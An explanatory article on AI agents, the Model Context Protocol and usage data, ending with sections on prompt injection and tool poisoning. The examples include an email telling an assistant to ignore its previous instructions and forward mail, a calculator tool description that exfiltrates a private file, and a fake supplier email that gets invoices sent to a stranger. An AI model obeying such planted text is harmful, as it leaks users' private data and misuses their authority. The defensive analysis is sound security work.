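# AI agents and tool-access protocols: how risk changes when language models can act

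## How a language model acts through tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chat-only system, a person reads that text and decides what to do, so the model affects the world only through that person. An AI agent is the same kind of model run by software that offers it tools, which are functions outside the model such as "send email" or "run query". The software carries out the functions the model picks, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again, until the task ends or somebody stops it. Agents now read mail, query company databases, run code and make payments.

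The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for attaching tools to language models, has spread through the industry since November 2024 and made many more tools easy to attach to any one model. This is relevant to three risks: an outsider may manipulate a model that holds someone else's permissions, the model may make a mistake that takes effect before anyone notices, and a user may set an agent to work on something harmful. How much tools worsen each risk is an empirical question, and readers need to know what passes between the model, the application and the tool to understand the evidence.

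### The loop

The application sends the model the user's request along with a written list of tools and instructions for using them. Developers train models to respond with a short structured request, known as a tool call, instead of ordinary prose when a tool would help. The tool call contains the tool's name and the values to run it with, but it is only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". A conventional program reads the tool call, runs the tool and adds the output to what the model reads next.

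The model keeps no memory from one run to the next. In a weather example from OpenAI's guide to function calling, the application therefore sends the model the tool's definition, the original question, the model's tool call and the tool's output for the second run. The model uses these to answer that it is 25°C in Paris. A task with forty steps works the same way, but the text sent to the model is much longer.

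Anthropic's developer documentation distinguishes tools that run in the developer's own application, such as command-line and text-editor tools, from tools that run on Anthropic's machines, such as web search. In both cases, ordinary software executes the model's call, and can also check it, refuse it or hold it until a person has reviewed it.

A single tool call amounts to a lookup, but a model acts as an agent when it makes a chain of calls that nobody wrote down in advance. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. The model transcribes each photo, picks out the vendor and the amount, chooses a category and files the expense through the company's system. If the system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the model has no script to follow, and may ask whether it should fetch the expense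 policy from the shared drive, read it and try again. Anthropic divides such an agent into four parts: the model, the tools, the environment it runs in, and a "harness" of instructions and limits, which might forbid the model to submit any expense without the user's confirmation.

Some tools carry much more risk than others. Reading a calendar changes nothing, but an action tool changes something outside the model, and some of its actions are irreversible. Nobody can unsend an email, and recovering a completed payment may cost more than the payment is worth. The model writes calls to read-only tools and action tools in the same format.

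### Host, client and server

MCP standardizes the stretch between the application and the tool. How the application talks to the model is left to each developer. The architecture chapter of the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), gives three kinds of program a role:

- The **host** is the AI application that the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a code editor. It runs the conversation with the model, controls which connections exist and enforces the rules on consent.
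- A **client** is a component inside the host. The host creates one client for each server, and a client communicates with that server only.
- A **server** is a program that offers tools. It may run on the user's own computer or on a company's machines across the internet.

An introductory guide from the Model Context Protocol project uses the editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor creates one client when a user connects it to Sentry, an error-monitoring service, and another when the user adds a server for local files. Servers can supply documents and ready-made prompts as well as the tools that let a model act.

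Under MCP's design principles, a server should receive only the context it needs. It should not be able to see into other servers or read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. The model's input is not separated in this way. The host merges the tools of every connected server into one registry, and the results of every call go back into one conversation, so a paragraph from a public web page and a row from a private payroll table can end up a few lines apart in the text the model reads.

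### The tool list

A model can call a tool only if it has been given information about it, so the client sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool it offers. The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool. Its entry has a name (`get_weather`), a title to display to people, a plain-English description ("Get current weather information for a location") and an argument schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the inputs the tool needs. The weather tool requires one piece of text, called `location`.

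The model relies mainly on each tool's description when it chooses between tools, and whoever runs the server writes that description. The server may also attach annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour, for example that it only reads data or that it can destroy data. Clients must treat these hints as untrusted unless they trust the server that supplied them.

A server may add or change tools while an application is in use and notify subscribed clients, which then fetch the list of tools again. Tool names are only supposed to be unique within one server, so if two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart.

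According to the maintainers' roadmap, published on the Model Context Protocol blog on 22 August 2026, a server with a hundred tools gives the model all hundred descriptions before the user has asked anything, and models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. The maintainers have started work on a scheme in which a server first offers a small entry point, then reveals more of its catalogue as the conversation becomes more specific.

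### One call and its reply

Suppose that a firm's accounts server offers a tool called `find_invoices`. When the model has written a call to it, the host passes the call to the right client, which sends the server this message:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_invoices",
    "arguments": {
      "supplier": "Harrow Paper",
      "status": "unpaid"
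    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

- `jsonrpc` gives the version of JSON-RPC, a general convention by which one program asks another to run a named procedure. MCP did not invent it.
- `id` is a number that the server repeats in its reply, so that the client can match the two.
- `method` states the kind of request. Here it is a tool call; for the tool list it would be `tools/list`.
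- `params` holds the details of the request. Inside it, `name` picks the tool and must match an entry in the list.
- `arguments` holds the values that the model chose. They have to fit the tool's schema.
- `_meta` carries housekeeping data from the client: which edition of the protocol it uses and which optional features it supports (none, in this case).

The model supplies only the name and the arguments. The client adds the rest.

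When the message travels over the web, the method and the tool's name also appear in the request's headers, which machines along the route can read without opening the body. According to Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates*, a server rejects a request if its headers don't match its body. A company can therefore put a gateway in front of its servers and have it block `send_payment` for everyone, using only the tool's name. To block only payments above a certain sum, the gateway would usually have to read the arguments as well.

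The reply repeats the `id` and contains the tool's output, usually as text but sometimes as structured data or an image. The `isError` field marks a run that failed, for example because a date was in the wrong format. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass these errors to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again. A server can also reply that it first needs more input, such as a missing username or the user's confirmation. The client then collects this input and repeats the original call with the input attached.

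### Login and permission

Before a tool call takes effect, the server can check whether the call is authorized, and the host can separately check whether the user consents to it.

For remote servers, MCP borrows from OAuth 2.1, a draft web standard by which a person grants one program limited access to an account on another without handing over a password. The sequence in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

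1. The client sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it, and the refusal tells the client where to find the login service and, ideally, which permission the request needs. A permission of this kind is a "scope", for example `files:read`.
2. The client opens a browser window at the login service, formally the authorization server. The person logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, a string of characters that stands for that grant.
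4. The client attaches the token to every later request. Each time, the MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for use with this particular server.
5. If a call needs more than the token covers, the server should refuse it and name the missing scope. The client can then go back to the person for a wider grant.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The MCP specification recommends least privilege, meaning a client should request only the scopes it needs for its current work.

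MCP leaves gaps in authorization by design. Authorization is optional, so a server without any login still conforms to the protocol. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages directly with the host skip the authorization procedure. They take their credentials from the environment, such as an access key in a settings file, and can do whatever the key allows. Where a token is used, it identifies the grant that permits a call but not the text that led the model to make it.

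According to the August roadmap on the Model Context Protocol blog, authorization also currently depends on a person approving access in a browser, but a growing share of callers are agents that run in the cloud while the user is absent, or that delegate part of their authority to sub-agents. The maintainers want a standard form of identity for such agents to replace "pasted API keys and long-lived tokens".

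Human approval is the host's check, in which a person must confirm a tool call before it runs. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show users a tool's inputs before sending them. It does not require these measures or prescribe how to involve the user, so practice varies by product. Anthropic says users of Claude's apps can set each action to always run, need approval or stay blocked. It also says people sometimes tune out repeated prompts during long tasks, so its coding product can instead present a whole plan for approval at the start.

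### What a standard changes

Without a common standard, each application needs a custom connector for every service it uses, so M applications and N services require up to M×N connectors. With a standard, each application implements the client side once and each service implements the server side once, for a total of M+N implementations. For 10 applications and 50 services, the count falls from as many as 500 to 60. Anthropic's November 2024 announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, made essentially this argument, saying that every new data source had needed its own custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale.

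A shared protocol reduces the amount of integration code but does not establish trust. When each assistant needed a separate connector for each tool (M×N), a developer who connected an assistant to a payroll system had at least looked at that system. With a shared protocol (M+N), a user can attach a server that the assistant's developer has never heard of, and the server's author cannot know which other tools will be used with it. Anthropic is more hopeful, arguing that an open protocol lets developers build security properties into the infrastructure once instead of patching each deployment separately. Both points can be true because everyone who implements a shared standard inherits its security rules and any gaps in them.

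### From plugins to a stateless protocol

In 2023, before MCP, OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT and then "function calling", which let developers describe their own functions to a model and receive structured calls in return. Both worked, but a connector built for one company's system could not be used with another's. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024. They reused ideas from the Language Server Protocol, which had solved a similar many-to-many problem between code editors and programming languages.

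MCP began as Anthropic's format and became a common one when competitors adopted it. OpenAI did so in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. In December 2025, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

The current specification, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth by the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Its main change was to make the protocol stateless, which means every request carries all the information a server needs to handle it, so any machine can answer. Previously, a client opened with a handshake and received a session number, and Google's engineers found that this tied each client to the one machine that stored the session. The maintainers also tightened the login rules and promised at least twelve months' notice before removing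 a feature, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns a label for it, and later calls include that label as an ordinary argument. The link between steps therefore depends on the model writing the label itself. It can copy a label wrongly, or copy one it should never have had, so the specification advises servers with a login to check on every call that the caller has the right to use the label.

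No newer specification had appeared by late November 2026. The August roadmap gives priority to agent identity, the handling of long tool lists, and events that a server can send unprompted, so that clients don't have to keep checking for results. On 11 November the lead maintainers announced a fixed schedule of two releases a year, in March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027 (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

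A second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to each other. Google introduced it in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that supports A2A publishes a short "agent card" listing its skills, its address and the login it requires. Another agent can then send it a task in ordinary language, follow the task's progress and collect the output. An MCP tool is a function with a fixed list of arguments, whereas an agent reached through A2A may plan, use its own tools and ask questions. The agent that sent the task need not know how the other one works. A purchasing agent might use both protocols, reading its own firm's accounts through MCP and raising a discrepancy with a supplier's billing agent through A2A.

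### An unpaid invoice, step by step

In this example of a task that goes well, a bookkeeper at a small printing firm uses an assistant with three MCP servers, one each for the inbox, the accounts database and outgoing mail. She asks it to find the unpaid invoice that Harrow Paper has written about and reply to the company.

| Step | What happens | What the model newly reads | Permission in use |
|---|---|---|---|
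| 1 | The host fetches the tool lists from the three servers and merges them | Names, descriptions and schemas of `search_inbox`, `find_invoices` and `send_email` | The access that the bookkeeper approved when she connected the servers |
| 2 | The bookkeeper types her request | The request | None |
| 3 | The model calls `search_inbox` with the sender "Harrow Paper" | The supplier's email: invoice HP-2047, for £1,840, fell due on 30 September; when will payment arrive? | Read mail |
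| 4 | The model calls `find_invoices` for unpaid invoices from that supplier | One database row: HP-2047, £1,840, approved, payment due to go out on 15 October | Read accounts |
| 5 | The model calls `send_email` with an address, a subject and a polite answer that gives the payment date; the host holds the call and shows it to the bookkeeper | Nothing | Human approval |
| 6 | She approves, and the mail server sends the message | A confirmation of delivery to the mail system | Send mail |
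| 7 | The model tells the bookkeeper what it did and makes no further call, which ends the loop | Nothing | None |

The host has run the model four times, and the model has made three tool calls. Only the `send_email` call used an action tool, and its effect cannot be undone.

The payment date moved from a private database into an email to another company. The bookkeeper wanted this. The accounts server checked that the assistant may read invoices, and the outgoing mail server checked that it may send mail, but neither permission specifically covers the transfer of information from one to the other. Neither server could check whether the payment date should go to this recipient, because neither received the whole conversation. The only check outside the model was the bookkeeper reading the draft at step 5, and there would have been none if she had set `send_email` to run without asking.

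The accounts permission in the example allows only reading. If the firm had connected the database with a key that could also release payments, all seven steps would have looked the same, and nobody would have had a reason to notice the extra permission.

### Prompt injection and tool poisoning

At step 3 the model read text that someone outside the firm had written. Such text can contain a prompt injection, which an attacker places where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. In Anthropic's example, an email in an inbox contains instructions for the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address, and a vulnerable model might comply. A model that complied would be a confused deputy, the security term for a program induced to use its legitimate authority on behalf of someone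 who lacks that authority.

Tool poisoning is prompt injection in a tool's description, the text the model read at step 1. The description of a harmless-looking calculator might include an instruction to read a private file first and pass its contents as an argument. That instruction is in the model's context from the start of the conversation, even if the user never asks for a calculation. The user may never see it, because an application can show the tool's title without the full description.

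## How much agents now act: downloads, usage logs and surveys

A model's tools limit what it can do, whether it is following a prompt injection or making its own mistake. The risk therefore depends partly on which tools people attach to models and how often models use them to change something.

Researchers estimate how much agents act from download statistics for public tools, one company's usage logs and surveys of people who build agents, because nobody has a count of all tool calls. These sources suggest very different levels of activity, mostly because they measure different things.

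### A census of public tools

The broadest count comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched the Smithery registry and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The search found 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that weren't servers or didn't describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, up from about 4,888 tools in January 2025.

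Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, then sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools fetch information, for example by querying a database or searching the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planning tools, work on information the agent already has. Action tools edit files, send emails, click through websites or transfer cryptocurrency. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning labelled samples without seeing the model's answers, and their labels for these three categories matched the model's 81% of the time.

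Of the published tools, 51% were for perception and 36% were for action. But some tools are far more popular than others, so Stein also collected monthly download counts for 3,854 of the servers from npm and PyPI, the standard public libraries for JavaScript and Python software. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65% in 16 months. (*How are AI Agents used?*, a UK AI Security Institute blog post on the same research, gives the starting share as 24%.) Among servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

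Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools, which open up a whole environment such as a web browser or a computer's command line. Their share of downloads grew from 41% to 50%, and 94% of those downloads included some ability to act. Microsoft's Playwright server, a prominent example, lets an agent operate a browser. Stein points out that these tools are harder to govern than narrow ones. A company can block a cryptocurrency transfer tool by name because its purpose is obvious, but a browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware. A gateway that blocks `send_payment` also won't stop an agent from paying through a form on a website.

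Software development and IT accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together made up 18% of the tools but only 5% of server downloads.

### What a download measures

A download shows that a machine fetched a package, but not whether an agent ever used it. A developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine for each job may download the same server many times. The counts also leave out ready-made connectors in Claude or ChatGPT, which don't come through npm or PyPI, and most servers that run remotely on a company's own machines. Stein warns that the figures may mainly show which tools developers are trying out.

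The 65% also depends on how Stein counts servers that bundle several tools, since each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has fifteen tools that act and five that read, each download adds fifteen uses to the total for acting and five to the total for reading, even if the agent only reads pages. The figure best describes what agents are equipped to do.

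Thirteen servers, the top 1% on npm, accounted for 79% of npm downloads, and the top thirteen on PyPI accounted for 43% of downloads there. Stein acknowledges that misclassifying a few popular servers could therefore affect the results. A handful of popular browser and computer-control packages could also have produced much of the rise in action tools, without much change in the thousands of other servers.

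Programmers are heavily overrepresented in the census. In Stein's comparison with earlier usage studies, computing and mathematical work makes up 92% of MCP downloads but 52% of use on Anthropic's developer platform. Office and administrative work makes up 1.1% of downloads and 15.1% of use. The census is a poor guide to how much agents do in ordinary offices. It gives much better evidence of a shift towards action tools among developers, because the shift also appears when Stein looks only at company-built servers.

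### Stakes and payments

Stein estimated the stakes by matching the tools to occupations and using a US Department of Labor survey in which workers report how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and money. Stein treats scores above 75 on the survey's 0-to-100 scale as high stakes and scores from 50 to 75 as medium. Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration. Finance was the main exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicted, though that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations.

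The ratings describe occupations, so they can mislead about individual tools. Stein found medical tools that process images but none that authorize prescriptions, so a high-stakes occupation can have fairly low-stakes tools. Conversely, a tool for deleting files counts as medium-stakes if systems administrators use it, but it could erase the only copy of a customer database.

Stein counted 47 public servers with payment capabilities in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. Stein used Claude to grade how independently each server could pay. The lowest grade went to servers that only display invoices or payment histories, and the next to those that create a payment link for someone else to use. Servers that pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal were graded higher, and those that execute a transaction directly, for example on a blockchain, were graded highest. Stein found a trend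 towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and receive less regulatory oversight.

The number of payment servers doesn't measure how much money agents move. Publishing a server has also become easy, because AI can write most of the code. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Some of the growth in published tools may therefore be projects that hardly anyone uses.

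### One million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that models made through Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so Claude read each call in its context and classified it.

According to Claude's classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

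The 73% figure probably overstates the human involvement visible in these logs. When the researchers checked Claude's work, its findings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For instance, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic can't see. Even when a human was involved "in some way", they may not have approved the particular call.

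Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent appeared to be working. The researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

| Type of activity | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
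| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |

In this table, everyday office tasks score high on autonomy and low on risk. The scores are rough, and Anthropic recommends using them only to compare activities. The researchers couldn't tell whether the trades were executed, and they believe many apparent data thefts were security tests. They also left out groups with too few calls or customers, so the table omits dangerous uses that only a few customers attempted.

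Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. Anthropic sampled individual calls, which gives extra weight to agents that make many of them. A coding agent that edits files 200 times is more likely to appear in the sample than an agent that settles an invoice in three calls. The study also covers only one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026, and agents built on other companies' models may behave differently.

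### Longer runs and fewer approvals

Anthropic can follow complete sessions only in its own products, so it studied supervision in Claude Code, its coding agent. It measured how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell because many new users had arrived and people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

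Running time rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, and that models could handle more autonomy than users give them. The researchers note that running time is an imperfect measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on in roughly 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

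That is plausible, but the figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start than those who gave up. Nor does an interruption necessarily mean that the user spotted a danger. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

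Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the times it stopped, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

Interrupting an agent works well for code, which people can usually test and correct before releasing it. It works less well for an email or a payment, since the action may be complete before the user reacts. Supervision also seems to be less common on harder tasks. In the public API logs, a human appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones.

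### Why 65% and 0.8% can both be right

If action tools account for 65% of downloads, it may seem odd that only 0.8% of calls are irreversible. The two percentages have little in common:

| | Stein: 65% | Anthropic: 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Tools on the servers people download | Calls that models make |
| What qualifies | The tool can change something outside the model | The particular action appears impossible to undo |
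| Agents covered | Those whose users install public MCP servers from npm or PyPI | Those built on Claude through Anthropic's public API |

Suppose a developer installs a server with 20 tools, 13 of which (65%) can act. Her agent then makes 500 calls: 350 read files and web pages, 146 edit files that she can restore from an earlier version, and 4 send emails. Only the emails, 0.8% of the calls, are irreversible. An agent can therefore have mostly action tools and still make few irreversible calls.

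A rate of 0.8% is small, but it amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions in one million calls and 8 million in one billion. Most of these are presumably things the user wanted, like the bookkeeper's reply to Harrow Paper. The safety risk depends on how many were mistaken or manipulated, and how many of those a person could have caught. Anthropic's headline figures don't show either number. No human appeared to be involved in 270,000 of every million calls, but those could include none of the 8,000 irreversible actions or all of them. If humans were involved in irreversible actions as often as in other calls, about 2,160 of the 8,000 would have gone ahead without human involvement.

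The 0.8% share of irreversible actions would also be different if Anthropic had counted tasks instead of tool calls. Only one of the three calls by the bookkeeper's assistant, the email, was irreversible, but every task of that kind ends with an irreversible action. Long coding sessions with hundreds of file edits also lower the average, so 0.8% may badly understate how often an office assistant takes an irreversible action.

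### Growth during 2026

Use of MCP has grown a great deal since the period both studies cover. Most published figures count downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the packages programmers use to build MCP clients and servers. Model Context Protocol's *The New MCP Roadmap* gives close to half a billion downloads a month in July 2026. Anthropic put the figure at more than 400 million that month, four times as many as at the start of the year. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*, relays a company figure from November of over 700 million, up from roughly 90 million a year earlier.

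These numbers reflect actual use even less closely than Stein's, because developers use SDKs to build software that may never run an agent. Stein's 14 million monthly downloads were of finished servers, so comparing that total with 700 million would greatly exaggerate the growth.

A commercial catalogue, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026), gives a newer count of servers. In December it listed 78,140 servers and had download counts for 24,806 of them, totalling about 99 million downloads in 30 days. Ten listings accounted for roughly 65% of those downloads, a heavy concentration consistent with what Stein found. The catalogue uses different sources from Stein's and is not a research study, so its total is only a rough indication of growth.

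Some companies have released counts of tool calls, which are better evidence of use than downloads. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August as in January, and the number more than doubled in the final month. However, the foundation has an interest in publicizing MCP's success, and a multiple can be large simply because the starting number was small.

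The foundation also says that Resend, an email delivery service, handled more than one million MCP calls in one month. Some of those calls may have been lookups, but if only one in ten sent a message, agents would have sent more than 100,000 emails through Resend that month.

There is less information about use inside ordinary companies. The Japanese trade publication @IT's *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* (roughly, "MCP is no longer anything special") cites Pinterest, whose MCP tools run about 66,000 times a month. Pinterest estimates that this saves 7,000 hours of work, or a little over six minutes per use.

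Anthropic later studied Claude Code again, using data from about 400,000 sessions and 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It mainly examined whether people without coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work, but it also reported that Claude Code's users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### What builders report

To learn why an agent has its tools and what happens to its work afterwards, researchers have to ask the people who build agents, because downloads and logs don't show this. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Stein cites their survey as evidence that companies keep agents under close control.

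Only 86 of the 306 respondents had a system in production or in a pilot, and 60 of them answered the question about steps. Of those 60, 68% said their agent took fewer than ten steps before a human had to intervene, and 47% said fewer than five. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the first figure. This sample wasn't random, because Pan and colleagues recruited people through events at the University of California, Berkeley, and through professional networks. They warn against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common practices are.

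The interviews explain some of the caution. In 16 of the 20 cases, developers had laid out the sequence of work in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Another agent investigates software failures but can only read the system, so it writes a report and an engineer makes any changes. Teams told the researchers that they accepted such limits because reliability was their biggest problem. Security was a lower priority, and they often relied on the same limits for it.

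The survey also suggests that agents are used outside software more than the other sources indicate. Pan and colleagues let respondents name several fields that an agent served; 48% named technology and 44% named finance and banking. A survey counts each system once, so an agent that handles a few insurance claims a day has the same weight as a coding agent that makes thousands of calls, even though the insurance agent would barely show up in usage logs.

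Self-reports also have gaps. People describe how they designed a system, which may differ from how their colleagues use it a year later. Companies that forbid staff to discuss their agents are missing, and teams whose projects failed had little reason to take part. Respondents also did not supply records showing how many emails their agents sent, or how often the person responsible for approving an action read it.

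A limit on steps is also a poor measure of the damage an agent can do within it. In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The bookkeeper's assistant passed private information to another company in three calls, which would put it in the group with fewer than five steps.

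## Why acting would change the risk: the arguments

Usage records show that agents act a great deal, but not whether an agent is more dangerous than a chat-only system built on the same model. The three main arguments that an agent is more dangerous concern manipulation by outsiders, the model's own errors and deliberate misuse. Each could be right without the others. For example, an agent that ignored every hostile email could still pay the wrong supplier by mistake or carry out a theft for its user.

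### Manipulation

The argument about manipulation has three premises:

1. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart.
2. An agent holds authority that its user has given it, such as permission to read accounts and send mail.
3. Some of the text that an agent reads comes from people who don't have that authority.

If all of these are true, whoever writes what an agent reads can sometimes borrow the user's authority.

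The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics, so the engineers had given it permission to write to the directory where those were kept. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for his debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

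Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular write. He found no good patch, because a check for the company's directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. He favoured "capabilities", references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A customer who wanted output in a file would then have to give the compiler his own permission to write there, and this customer had none for the billing file.

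With a language model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness by writing ordinary prose. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker reaches the model only through content the model retrieves. They built a test assistant that could read mail, look up contacts and send messages. It used prepared content and had no connection to real systems. A hostile email caused the assistant to forward the email's instructions to people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read and forward them too.

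An agent is harder to protect than Hardy's compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out three differences. The compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model's choice is probabilistic and depends on everything in its input. An agent's authority may also pass through several people and programs, and the hostile request arrives inside a document instead of as an explicit command. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that the uncertainty with an agent is about what the user wanted, rather than whom the deputy is serving, as in the traditional case. If a user asks an agent to open a web page and the page contains further instructions, the model can't reliably tell whether those are part of the job.

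### The invoice again, with one hostile email

Suppose a stranger emails the printing firm under the name "Harrow Paper". In the message, the stranger asks any AI assistant that reads it to collect the firm's unpaid invoices and send them to an outside address. The bookkeeper makes the same request as before, and `search_inbox` returns both the supplier's real email and the stranger's.

If the model treats the paragraph as part of its task, it calls `find_invoices` without naming a supplier and receives a list of everything the firm owes. It then calls `send_email` with the list and the stranger's address. The accounts server receives a valid token with permission to read, and the mail server receives one with permission to send, so neither rejects the call.

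That leaves the bookkeeper to catch the leak. If she reads the draft before approving it, she will probably notice a list of debts addressed to someone she doesn't know. If she has set `send_email` to run without her approval, she may learn of the leak only when somebody misuses the list.

Surapani and colleagues describe a more expensive version, in which a user asks an agent only to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a malicious payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The service that executes the payment can confirm which program made the call, but not that an email prompted it.

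Now suppose the bookkeeper uses a chat-only system and pastes both emails into it to get a draft reply. The same model reads the same hostile paragraph and may be just as likely to follow it. But it can't fetch invoices or send anything, so it can only put text on her screen, such as a false summary or a draft that gives the stranger's bank details as Harrow Paper's.

Such text can still do harm. Greshake and colleagues used hidden instructions to make Microsoft's Bing Chat coax a user into revealing his name. They also made it promise a gift card to anyone who followed a phishing link. Both attacks worked only if the user cooperated. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, describes the change that tools bring as a move from incorrect text to incorrect actions.

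*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally defines a slightly different case, in which an agent is a confused deputy if it accesses something that it is allowed to access but the user who gave the command is not. For example, an employee might ask for everyone's salary, and the agent might fetch it using its own administrative access to the personnel database. The company could prevent this by checking the employee's permissions before each call. The same check would not help the printing firm, because the bookkeeper is allowed to read the accounts and send mail. The stranger lacks permission, but neither server receives any information showing that a stranger is involved.

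### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The bookkeeper's assistant has all three, because it can read her private mail, any stranger can send messages to her inbox, and it can send information out with `send_email`. Willison cites an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub that provided all three by itself, since it could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code and publish changes.

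An agent can leak data through a tool that only fetches web pages, which Stein's census would count as a perception tool. The address of the requested page can contain stolen text, as can the address of an image or of a link that the user clicks. A chat window that displays links gives an attacker a weaker version of the same channel, if the model has access to private data.

Willison criticizes MCP in particular for encouraging people to combine tools from different sources. When researchers report a flaw of this kind in a finished product, the vendor can usually close the channel through which data escapes. But if a user connects an inbox from one company, a database from another and a browser from a third, no vendor is responsible for the combination.

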